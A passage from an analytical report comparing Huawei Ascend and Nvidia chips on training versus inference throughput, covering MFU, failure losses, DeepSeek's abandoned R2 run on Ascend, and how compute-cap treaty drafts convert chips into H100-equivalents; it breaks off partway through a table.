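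Nvidia chips can also have a low MFU. The American company Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s, Nvidia's rack-mounted B300 chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, and the model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token. That is about 2,050 tokens per second per chip, or 287 TFLOPS of useful work. Each chip's BF16 peak is 2,250 to 2,500 TFLOPS, so the MFU was 11 to 13 percent by the simple count.

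That is less than half of what Huawei reports for Pangu Ultra MoE, yet each Nvidia chip did about five times as much work. The two clusters were probably the same size, so the Beam run would have taken about 113 days at Pangu Ultra MoE's rate, instead of 22.

The Beam run also shows that a single pair of runs cannot establish a chip's relative value, even when the arithmetic is right. By this count, a B300 delivered less useful work than DeepSeek got from an H800, although the B300's BF16 peak is more than twice as high. Beam uses fewer parameters per token, so its overheads are spread over less arithmetic, and the 21.9 days may include interruptions. Dividing Pangu Ultra MoE's throughput by Beam's would give a ratio of 0.19, which would make the Ascend chip look better against the B300 than against the older H800.

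### Failures, restarts and checkpoints

Throughput in a normal training step leaves out the time a cluster loses to faults and to saving checkpoints, the copies of the model from which a run restarts. Let *c* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *τ* the time between checkpoints, *r* the time to restart and *M* the average time between faults. Each fault costs the restart plus, on average, half an interval of lost work, so the share of time lost is roughly

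$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\tau/2 + r}{M}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that saving takes one minute every half hour, a restart takes 20 minutes and a fault stops the run every eight hours. The cluster then loses about 11 percent of its time.

Faults interrupt training more often on weaker chips, even if each one is as reliable as an Nvidia chip, because the job needs more of them. At a training ratio of 0.16, a developer needs about 12,600 910Bs to match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, so faults come about six times as often. Each chip therefore loses more time to faults as the job grows, and a ratio measured on a small cluster or in a single step does not include that loss.

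Meituan has published the most about failures on a large domestic cluster. 杨 reports that the company cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70 percent by handling communication errors better, letting the run continue with fewer or more chips, and automating recovery. Tech Buzz China attributes the same percentage to Huawei. The benefit can't be judged without the original failure rate. In the invented example, 70 percent fewer faults would reduce the lost time from 11 to about 5.5 percent. If faults had originally occurred every two hours, the loss would fall from 32 to 12 percent.

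Meituan also guarded against errors that do not stop the run, such as a faulty chip flipping a single bit, which can corrupt the model unnoticed. Its engineers checked for flipped bits and used operations that give exactly the same result every time, so that repeating a calculation exposes a fault. They put repaired network links back into use only after a stress test.

Meituan says that the run finished without rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. A rollback discards a stretch of training because the model has gone wrong, and a loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction errors. DeepSeek reported much the same for V3, trained on H800s, and *Pangu Ultra* reports no loss spikes. These statements are good evidence that training on Ascend can be numerically stable. They don't show how often hardware failures interrupted training, because a cluster can crash every few hours and still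 produce a smooth loss curve.

LongCat's total computing time gives a rough limit on how much of it was lost. At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, or 1.75 million accelerator-days on 50,000 chips. The cluster therefore ran at full speed for the equivalent of 88 percent of the time if "millions of accelerator-days" means two million, but only 44 percent if it means four million. Tabbit gives the duration as "more than a month", which fits the higher share better but does not rule out the lower one.

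Tech Buzz China estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days, assuming that the cluster made progress 40 to 75 percent of the time and taking an MFU of 30 percent from Pangu Ultra MoE. The estimate agrees with Meituan's account, but this does not confirm that the cluster lost so much time. It implies an average of 68 TFLOPS per chip over the whole run, including lost time. Pangu Ultra MoE reached 56 TFLOPS per chip excluding lost time, and its MFU is 30 percent because it counts operations more generously. LongCat's pace is therefore compatible with very little lost time.

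If Tech Buzz China's range applied to the 910B, and DeepSeek's chip-hours already included time lost to its own interruptions, the training ratio would fall from 0.16 to between 0.06 and 0.12. The upper end is plausible for a very large cluster. The lower end would mean more than half of the cluster's time was wasted, and neither Meituan nor Huawei has published anything that supports a loss that large.

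Reliability measures also reduce throughput on Nvidia clusters. For Beam, Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs until they were needed. If the spares are counted as part of the training cluster, its throughput per chip is 11 percent lower. The spares would count toward a compute cap because they are installed hardware, but published training figures usually cover only the chips assigned to the run.

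The published Ascend runs are also a favorable sample. Huawei and Meituan had commercial reasons to show that domestic chips can train large models, and both used large engineering teams to do it. A developer whose run fails, as DeepSeek's reportedly did, has little reason to publish its throughput. Ordinary developers will probably get lower ratios, as the institute's starting point of 11.67 percent suggests. But Ascend software is still improving quickly, so a ratio from a 2025 run may already understate what an expert team can do with the same chips.

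## Failed runs and developers' choices of chip

Most leading Chinese AI companies train their models on Nvidia chips, while many use Ascend for inference. This and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend suggest that Ascend compares worse with Nvidia in training than in inference. The failure also suggests that a developer can spend months on a training run and end up without a model, a risk that throughput figures leave out. But we can't work out the size of the difference between training and inference from this evidence, because companies also choose chips based on price, availability, their existing code and the government's wishes.

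### DeepSeek's R2

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to use Ascend instead of Nvidia. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), published in the Financial Times that August, reported that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training R1's successor, R2, on Ascend. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on the chips. It switched to Nvidia for training and chose Ascend for inference, although DeepSeek and Huawei were still working to make R2 run on it. The account comes from unnamed sources, and neither company responded to the newspaper's questions.

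One of these people called the Ascend problems the main reason that R2 missed its planned launch in May. Another said that labeling the training data had also taken longer than expected. In June, TechNode (2025), citing The Information, had instead reported that H20s, the weaker chips Nvidia made for China, were in short supply and that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance. These explanations are compatible, because the US began to require a license for H20 exports in April 2025, which made Nvidia chips scarcer at about the time DeepSeek was struggling with Ascend.

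It is unclear which technical problem stopped R2. Olcott and Wu cite industry insiders who say that Chinese chips in general are less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links and worse software, but they don't say which of these problems was responsible. The complaint about links fits ordinary 910B servers better than a 384-chip supernode, whose network was faster than the H800's in Huawei's tests. Olcott and Wu also don't give the Ascend model, the number of chips or the stage of training. Frequent crashes, numerical errors or very low speed could each have made the run fail, and only low speed is a throughput problem.

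Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run that spring shows that Ascend could handle a large model, but Huawei had designed that model around the chip, whereas DeepSeek had built its earlier models and software around Nvidia. Ritwik Gupta, a Berkeley researcher who follows Huawei's AI work, told the Financial Times that Huawei was having "growing pains" and would probably solve them eventually.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

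DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in a smaller version, Flash, and a larger one, Pro. It is well established that V4 used Ascend chips for inference from the first day. DeepSeek said Pro's price could fall sharply once Huawei's 950 supernodes were available in large numbers.

The companies have said less about training. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei claimed its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips but did not say whether it had done the same with V4. Fortune (2026) attributed the claim about Ascend to DeepSeek, probably by mistake, since The Jakarta Post (2026) also gives Huawei as the source. Tech Buzz China points out that Huawei did not specify the stage of training. Huawei could have meant a share of the initial training on trillions of tokens, or only some of the much smaller post-training.

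DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that the company tested, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, a method for overlapping calculation with the exchange of tokens between experts. The method made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and generating answers for reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. However, the paper describes the training software in Nvidia's terms, which suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips. In the backward pass, for example, each "streaming multiprocessor", Nvidia's name for a processor core, has its own buffer for gradients.

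The strongest evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. DePue searched for the combination of hardware and starting settings that would reproduce these traces. He found that V4-Flash had started on a B200 or B300 and V4-Pro on a GB200 or GB300, all of them Blackwell chips. The method was right for each of 24 other models whose developers had named their hardware.

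DePue notes that the fingerprint shows where a model started, which is evidence but not proof that the same chips trained it. Huawei's claim could also be true, because Ascend chips could have done some of Flash's post-training without erasing the fingerprint. Most likely, then, Nvidia chips did the initial training of both versions, and Ascend chips did part of Flash's post-training and part of the inference.

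Reports from June 2026 of V4 training on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs refer to work by a Huawei-led team, not by DeepSeek (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was probably the Shenzhen institute's project.

### How other developers divide the work

DeepSeek's division of work is common in China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. In April 2026, Reuters (*China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips*) cited a report by The Information that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's newest chips to prepare for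 V4.

The table combines these reports with DePue's fingerprints. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800.

| Developer | Chips for training | Reported plans or orders for Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nvidia (plan reported in 2025) | Inference; large order in 2026 |
| Tencent | Nvidia (plan reported in 2025); newest model tested started on Hopper | Inference; large order in 2026 |
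| Alibaba | Newest model tested started on Hopper | Large order in 2026 |
| Zhipu, Xiaomi, StepFun | Newest models tested started on Hopper | – |
| Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Ant Group | Newest models tested started on Blackwell | – |
| iFlytek | Domestic chips, since 2024 | – |
| Meituan | Domestic chips, probably Ascend | – |

Some companies do train on Chinese chips. The speech recognition company iFlytek reportedly became the first to train a large language model entirely on Chinese hardware, with Spark 3.5 in January 2024. A reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. Huawei sent engineers to iFlytek, Baidu and Tencent to help them adapt software written for Nvidia chips, so the help it gave DeepSeek was not unusual. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model.

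DeepSeek may try again to train a model on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites STAR Market Daily, a Chinese newspaper, which attributes the plan to several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 series would be the core training hardware. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

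### What a choice of chip reveals

If companies chose chips only for their performance, their preference for Nvidia in training would show that the divergence is above 1, but not how far above. A company with a fixed stock of both kinds of chip gets the most work done by using Ascend for the workload where its equivalence ratio is higher, and the best division of work is the same whether the divergence is 1.05 or 3.

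Knowing the chips' prices isn't enough to infer the size of the divergence from a company's choice of chip. Blablová and Rahman put the 910B at about $16,000 and the H100 at $44,000 when it came out, so a 910B cost 0.36 times as much. A company that cared only about cost would use the 910B for any work in which its performance ratio was above 0.36. With an inference ratio of 0.38 and a training ratio of 0.35, it would run its models on Ascend and train them on Nvidia chips, and the divergence would be about 1.09. It would make the same choice with an inference ratio of 0.48 and a training ratio of 0.16, but the divergence would be 3.

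Companies also have reasons to train on Nvidia chips that have little to do with throughput:

- **Supply.** A company can serve a model from many separate groups of chips, but a large training run needs thousands of matching chips on one network. Huawei made about 200,000 910Bs in 2024, shared among many developers, while about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China. A large matching cluster was therefore probably easier to build with Nvidia chips.
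- **Existing code.** The backward pass gives developers more code to rewrite for training than for inference. Blablová and Rahman also report that developers often describe Huawei's CANN platform as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek designed its V4 software to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference, which would be hard to preserve if the two ran on different companies' chips.
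- **The cost of failure.** V4's training suffered from loss spikes. Rollbacks helped only for a while, and DeepSeek found two remedies without fully understanding why they worked. On an unfamiliar chip, engineers would also have to consider whether the hardware or its software was at fault.

Government pressure also pushes inference toward Ascend. In August 2025 Beijing told technology companies to justify their orders of H20s. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Beijing had also warned them against buying the chip, citing security and quality concerns. Moving inference to Ascend lets a company show support for domestic chips without risking its most important training run.

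Huawei's product range has the same effect. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 Ascends to be 950PRs, and says Huawei designed them for prefill because fast memory was scarce. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter, so for most of 2026 a company that wanted Huawei's newest chip had to buy one designed for inference.

The same caution applies when a company chooses Ascend for training. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, partly because of pressure to build an all-Chinese system. The V5 plan could therefore make sense even if Ascend's training ratio is low.

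DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascend is better evidence than the plans of companies that never tried the chips for training. DeepSeek had official encouragement to use Ascend and Huawei's engineers in its office, and it still went back to Nvidia. Habit alone is unlikely to explain that. But DeepSeek had trouble getting a run to work at all, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast the chips would have been in a successful run.

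### When a run never finishes

An equivalence ratio measured in a normal training step assumes that the run will eventually produce a model. To include the risk of failure, let *R* be the training ratio while a run is going well, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* the share of a full run that a failed attempt uses up. A developer who keeps trying has on average (1 − *p*)/*p* failures before the first success. If runs on Nvidia chips always succeed, the ratio for finished models is

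$$R_{\text{finished}} = \frac{R}{1 + q\,\dfrac{1-p}{p}}$$

Suppose *R* is 0.6 and a failed attempt uses up half of a full run. If half of all attempts succeed, the ratio falls to 0.4. If one in ten succeeds, it is 0.11, and if none do, it is zero. DeepSeek's training ratio on R2 was zero, however fast the chips were between faults. The formula also leaves out the effects of delay, which can matter more than the wasted chip time. One of the Financial Times' sources said that the delay to R2 had made DeepSeek lose ground to its rivals.

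An average training ratio across developers can't show that some runs failed. If nine developers had a ratio of 0.3 and a tenth never finished a run, counting the tenth as zero would give an average of 0.27, which matches none of the ten. The published average would probably be 0.3, because the tenth would have no finished run to report.

A developer's chance of success with Ascend can also change quickly. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of the software libraries it uses, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. If V5 succeeds on Ascend in 2027, DeepSeek's training ratio will have risen from zero in about two years.

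## How large the divergence is

For a 910C and an H100-class chip, the divergence is probably between 2 and 3 if the Nvidia owner trains mostly in FP8, and between 1.2 and 1.8 if both owners train in BF16. Time lost to failures could raise both figures. These estimates combine separate sources, because nobody has published tests of both training and inference on the same Ascend and Nvidia chips.

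### The ratios side by side

All ratios in the table are per package. Where the tested chip was probably a 910B, the figure in brackets is for a 910C that uses its arithmetic units equally well. A dash means the figure is missing or unclear.

| Work | Ascend chip (unit in the source) | Nvidia chip | Formats, Ascend / Nvidia | Ascend chips | Who produced the figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
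| Prefill, on paper | 910C (package) | H100 | INT8 / FP8 | 1 | Specifications | 0.76 |
| Memory-bound decode, on paper | 910C (package) | H100 | Same width | 1 | Specifications | 0.96 |
| Attention alone | 910C (die, doubled) | H800 | 16-bit / 16-bit | 1 die | Huawei; DeepSeek | 0.75–0.90 |
| Prefill | 910C (package) | H100 | INT8 / FP8 | 16 per group | Huawei and SiliconFlow; SGLang | 0.90 |
| Decode | 910C (package) | H100 | INT8 / FP8 | 160 | Huawei and SiliconFlow; SGLang | 0.84–0.94 |
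| Decode, later software | 910C (package) | H100 | – / FP8 | 144 | Huawei; SGLang | 1.01–1.10 |
| Inference, stage unknown | 910C (–) | H100 | – | – | Press reports of a DeepSeek test | 0.60 |
| Training, on paper | 910C (package) | H100 | BF16 / BF16 | 1 | Specifications | 0.76 |
| Training, on paper | 910C (package) | H100 | BF16 / FP8 | 1 | Specifications | 0.38 |
| Training, 1B dense model | Probably 910B3 (one die per package) | H100 | BF16 / BF16 | 2 | He and colleagues | 0.25–0.29 (0.63–0.69) |
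| Training, same model | Probably 910B3 (one die per package) | H100 | BF16 / BF16 | 32 | He and colleagues; H100 figure estimated | – (0.53–0.57) |
| Training, Pangu Ultra MoE | Probably 910B (one die per package) | H800 | BF16 / mostly FP8 | About 6,000 | Huawei; DeepSeek | 0.16 (0.31–0.44) |
| Training, LongCat-2.0 | Not named (–) | H800 | – / mostly FP8 | 50,000 | Meituan; DeepSeek | 0.19, or 0.38 if the "chips" were dies |
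| Post-training, DeepSeek-V4 | 910C (die, converted) | H800 | BF16 (assumed) / mostly FP8 | – | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute; DeepSeek | 0.35–0.75 |
| Inference, modelled | 950DT (package) | GB300 | – | – | Tech Buzz China | 0.30–0.34 |
| Training, modelled | 910C or 950DT (package) | GB300 | – | – | Tech Buzz China | 0.10–0.13 |

DeepSeek's revenue figures for the 950DT are not in the table because DeepSeek did not name the chip it compared them with.

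A divergence means little unless both ratios concern the same Ascend chip, the same class of Nvidia chip and teams of similar skill. Dividing the 910C's prefill ratio of 0.90 by the 0.16 from the Pangu run gives 5.6, but at least half of that is the difference between a 910C and a 910B. These pairings are fairer:

| Inference ratio | Training ratio | Training formats, Ascend / Nvidia | Divergence |
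|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, Huawei's serving test | 0.63–0.69, two devices | BF16 / BF16 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 0.90, Huawei's serving test | 0.53–0.57, 32 devices | BF16 / BF16 | 1.6–1.7 |
| 0.90, Huawei's serving test | 0.31–0.44, about 6,000 chips | BF16 / mostly FP8 | 2.0–2.9 |
| 0.76–0.96, on paper | 0.38, on paper | BF16 / FP8 | 2.0–2.5 |
| 0.30–0.34, modelled against a GB300 | 0.10–0.13, modelled against a GB300 | – | 2.4–3.4 |

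The comparison that uses the 6,000-chip run has different reference chips for inference (H100) and training (H800). If DeepSeek's better H800 results are used as the inference baseline instead, the divergence is 1.9 to 2.7, so switching reference chips makes little difference.

The Shenzhen institute's project is a useful check because it definitely used 910Cs. The divergence is 1.8 to 2.6 if the institute counted operations as generously as Huawei does, and 1.2 if it counted strictly.

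The inference ratio is also uncertain. If the 910C delivers only 60 percent of an H100's inference throughput, the divergence is about 0.9 using the two-device training test and 1.4 to 1.9 using the Pangu run. The 60 percent figure deserves little weight, but if correct, it would remove the divergence between chips that both train in BF16.

### Liang's four-to-one claim

Only one published estimate covers both training and inference. It began as a test of a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip.

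The remark comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which translates selected answers, describes the document as a PDF "claiming to be" the transcript. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused a further round of fundraising and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. That suggests the transcript is real, but some of its numbers could still be wrong.

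Liang reportedly used the four-to-one ratio twice. According to Tech Buzz China, he told investors that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that he also said training a model as large as today's largest would take 50,000 GB300s or about 200,000 Ascend 950s.

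If the four-to-one ratio held for both training and inference, the divergence would be 1. But Liang may have been comparing rated speeds. A GB300 has about 4.5 times the FP8 peak of an Ascend 950, which he could have rounded down to four when speaking to investors.

Tech Buzz China examined the claim with Ryan Cunningham, who writes the newsletter Machine Yearning. They concluded that a GB300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of a 950DT and about five times its raw computing speed. They estimated that one GB300 matches three to five Ascend chips in delivered inference, or 2.9 to 3.3 if they are 950DTs, and eight to ten 910Cs or 950DTs in frontier training. By the training estimate, Liang's 50,000 GB300s would correspond to 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, not 200,000.

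These figures come from a model whose full calculations are in a companion piece on Machine Yearning, but the article gives enough other numbers for a partial check.

**Inference.** Cunningham's model gives 16,000 Ascends a theoretical capacity of 6.9 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a realistic capacity of 3.1 to 4.8 trillion. In a public benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day. Per chip, that is 2.5 times the theoretical Ascend figure and 3.7 to 5.7 times the realistic one, which roughly matches the published range. The realistic figure allows for downtime and uneven demand, but the Nvidia benchmark result does not. The benchmark also used shorter prompts and software optimized for Nvidia. These differences make Ascend look worse, so the lower end of the range is more believable.

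**Training.** The article estimates that training a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. On 50,000 chips, that would take 49 days with 950DTs and, in theory, about five days with GB300s. Dividing the operations by the number of chips and the training time in seconds gives 113 TFLOPS of useful work per 950DT and about 1,100 per GB300, a ratio of 9.8.

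The GB300 figure is optimistic, at about 25 percent of the chip's FP8 peak. DeepSeek reached 17 percent on H800s when it trained V3, and at that utilization the GB300's lead would be about 7x. Reflection AI got 287 TFLOPS from each GB300 when it trained Beam, which would reduce the lead to 2.5x, though Beam's design makes high utilization harder.

The Ascend figure, like the article's LongCat estimate, assumes an MFU of 30 percent and a cluster that makes progress 40 to 75 percent of the time. Huawei's Pangu run reached an MFU of only 14 to 20 percent by the simple count of operations that Cunningham uses for the work itself, so the MFU assumption looks too high. The assumption about productive time is too low, because it subtracts communication delays that already lower the MFU. Multiplying the two assumptions gives 12 to 22.5 percent, which is close to Pangu's range, so the errors may largely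 cancel.

The published range of eight to ten times is also much too narrow. The article gives a range of 33 to 146 days on 950DTs, which would put the GB300 ahead by a factor of about 7 to 29.

### Why a GB300 ratio does not convert to an H100 ratio

It is tempting to turn "eight to ten Ascends per GB300" into an H100 figure by dividing by the GB300's advantage over the H100. But that advantage also depends on the workload. If *S* is a GB300's throughput divided by an H100's, then

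$$D_{\text{H100}} = D_{\text{GB300}} \times \frac{S_{\text{inference}}}{S_{\text{training}}}$$

On paper, *S* is 2.3 for FP8 work and 2.4 for decode limited by memory bandwidth. For prefill, it rises to 6.8 if the GB300 runs the model in FP4, which the H100 does not support.

Performance also depends on the network. Shan and colleagues got up to five times as much throughput from a rack of 72 GB200s as from B200s, although both use the same generation of silicon. They attribute the difference to the rack's network, which lets all 72 chips exchange tokens between experts at full speed. H100s have such links only in groups of eight, so a GB300 may outperform an H100 in inference by far more than the difference in their specifications.

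Suppose the divergence against a GB300 is 3. If a GB300 did five times the work of an H100 in inference and 2.3 times in training, the divergence against the H100 would be 6.5. If it did 2.3 times the work in inference and four times in training, the divergence would be 1.7. These multiples are invented, and no matched tests exist to replace them. Tech Buzz China's estimate therefore supports the view that Ascend compares worse in training than in inference, but it can't narrow the range for the H100.

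### Format, utilization and lost time

The divergence is the product of three factors:

$$D = F \times U \times L$$

*F* is the ratio of the chips' peak speeds in inference divided by the same ratio in training, so it reflects differences in number format. *U* is the same calculation for MFU, and *L* is the same calculation for the share of time a system spends on productive work.

| Factor | Range for a 910C against an H100 or H800 | Low end | High end |
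|---|---|---|---|
| Number format, *F* | 1–2 | Both train in BF16 | Nvidia chip trains entirely in FP8 |
| Utilization, *U* | 1.2–1.8 | Pangu ran on the slowest 910B | Pangu ran on the fastest 910B |
| Lost time, *L* | 1–2.4 | Both clusters lose the same share | Ascend cluster is productive 40 percent of the time |

The number-format factor, *F*, is 1.67 when the Nvidia chip does 80 percent of its training arithmetic in FP8. It is the best understood of the three factors because it follows from the hardware and the training recipe.

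**Utilization.** In Huawei's serving test, the 910C's MFU was 1.18 times the H100's. In training, Ascend's MFU was 0.83 to 0.91 times the H100's on two devices, about 0.70 to 0.75 times on 32, and 0.67 to 0.96 times the H800's in the Pangu run. Dividing 1.18 by these ratios gives a *U* of 1.3 to 1.4 on two devices, 1.6 to 1.7 on 32, and 1.2 to 1.8 in the Pangu run. The Pangu run was the largest, and its range contains the other two, so there is no clear sign that Ascend's relative utilization gets steadily worse with scale.

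**Lost time.** This factor has the least evidence. The estimates here assume that an Nvidia cluster is productive 95 percent of the time and that serving loses equally little time on both chips. *L* is then 1.08 for an Ascend cluster that is productive 88 percent of the time, the share implied by two million accelerator-days for LongCat-2.0. Cunningham's figures of 75 and 40 percent give 1.27 and 2.4. Values above 1.3 have little support, partly because his range includes communication delays. Yu found that inference on Ascend can lose time too, which would lower *L*.

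Multiplying the high ends of *F*, *U* and *L* would exaggerate the divergence, because *F* and *U* both depend on how much of DeepSeek's training ran in FP8. A larger FP8 share raises *F* but lowers *U*, since less of the throughput gap is then due to utilization. Their product stays between 2.0 and 2.9. With an *L* of up to 1.3, the divergence could reach about 3.7. If both sides train in BF16, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.3.

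### Is it the chip or the tuning?

A skeptic could argue that Ascend has no special weakness in training, since like-for-like tests show little divergence and the rest of the gap comes from number formats and how much work engineers have put into the software.

The best evidence for this is the matched test by He and colleagues, in which Ascend's MFU came within 9 percent of the H100's. Their AI agent's programs first overtook the standard software after three to five rounds of accepted changes on Ascend, compared with 12 to 20 on the H100. The final programs were 16 to 33 percent faster than the standard software on Ascend, compared with 5 to 9 percent for dense models on the H100. Ascend's standard training software evidently leaves more performance unused.

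Tuning may also inflate the inference ratio, because Huawei's engineers tuned only the Ascend side of the serving comparison. If equally intensive tuning of the H100 lowered the inference ratio to the 0.76 in the specifications, the divergence from the two-device test would be only 1.1. Ordinary Ascend users also struggle with inference, so comparing Huawei's best serving result with an ordinary developer's training run would reflect differences in skill more than differences in hardware.

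DeepSeek's own choices are ambiguous evidence of the divergence. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in September 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's training, but that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. A year later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed".

Other observations are harder to explain by tuning. Ascend's MFU fell by about a sixth on 32 devices with the standard software, while MFU for a smaller model fell by only 8 percent on 16 H100s. The Shenzhen institute tuned its software heavily, yet communication still took half the time in the training step it profiled. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training image-and-text models on Ascend, identifies two hardware limits in the 910B: 64 GB of memory, which risks interrupting the training of very large models, and links of only 64 GB/s between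 cards. DeepSeek also failed to train R2 on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers in its office. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

The 910C has more memory and a much faster network than the 910B, so it might use its arithmetic units better in a large run. That would put the divergence closer to 2 than to 3.

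The skeptic is probably right about most of the causes but wrong to conclude that the divergence is unimportant. The 910C lacks FP8 arithmetic, which better software cannot add, and this accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Most of the remaining factor of 1.2 to 1.8 could come from differences in tuning, and it could shrink within a year.

The BF16 and FP8 estimates therefore differ because the training recipes differ, while the spread within each estimate is mostly due to missing information. The range from 2.0 to 2.9 comes entirely from not knowing which 910B Huawei used for Pangu Ultra MoE. It does not include the additional uncertainty about the Nvidia serving baseline and lost time.

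DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's 950 series, which would be a better test because those chips support FP8. A 950DT's peak FP8 throughput is 0.51 times that of an H100. If tuning explains the rest of the gap, a well-optimized run should deliver 0.46 to 0.51 times an H100's throughput per chip. A result near 0.3 from an equally skilled team would be evidence of a weakness in large-scale training that software has not fixed.

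## What happens when a compute cap uses one ratio

A single ratio treats two states fairly only if both run the same mix of training and inference. Suppose an Ascend chip does 0.4 of an H100's work in training and 0.9 in inference. The best compromise is a rating of 0.6, which overstates the chip's training performance by a factor of 1.5 and understates its inference performance by the same factor. An error of that size matters little if the rating only decides which sites inspectors visit, but it matters a great deal if the rating decides how many chips a state may own.

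No such cap is in force, so the available definitions of equivalence come from drafts and proposals. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping US-China agreement to slow AI unlikely.

### How proposals define equivalence

One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOPS at FP16, or a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a chip's peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A 910C has a TPP of 752 × 16 = 12,032, so it counts as 0.76 of an H100 by either definition. Epoch AI starts from 8-bit speeds instead.

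The draft's two definitions can give different ratings for newer chips. By Nvidia's preliminary figures, a Rubin counts as 4.0 H100s by its 16-bit speed but 8.8 by its TPP at FP8. US export rules, which also use TPP, avoid this ambiguity by using the format that gives the highest value, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). The MIRI draft has no such rule for rating chips. Scher and colleagues chose arithmetic speed as their main measure because they think it matters more than other properties, such as memory.

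The draft uses the unit to define which clusters need monitoring. States must declare any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of arithmetic, or with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster of 910Cs would exceed the memory limit first. Ten 910Cs have exactly 1,280 GB, so an eleventh would bring the cluster under monitoring, while the arithmetic limit would allow 21. At this threshold, a 910C in effect counts as 1.6 H100s, about four times its on-paper training ratio against an H100 using FP8.

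Overcounting does little harm here because it only adds sites for inspectors to monitor. It also keeps unmonitored Ascend clusters weak. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s training in FP8 at 50 percent utilization would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows in a training run. Ten 910Cs training in BF16 at the same utilization would need more than eight years.

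The ceiling on training runs needs no equivalence ratio because it limits total operations, and 10²⁴ operations are the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. The draft counts an FP8 operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches to FP8 can finish the run sooner but can't make it larger.

The draft does not limit how many monitored chips a state may hold, but its governing council, initially the US and China, could limit annual chip production. The council would then need a conversion rate if the two countries made different chips. Inspectors would also check what the monitored chips were doing, and the treaty's technical body could restrict the bandwidth between chips so that they could run models but not train large ones.

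*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Four set no threshold. The other four limit the size of training runs, and two of them, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, also cap processing speed. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations per second equals the combined peak 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s.

Another approach is to limit electricity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, proposes a US-China deal on how many gigawatts of new data centers each side may build.

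| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | How a 910C would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training runs | 10²⁴ operations | No conversion needed |
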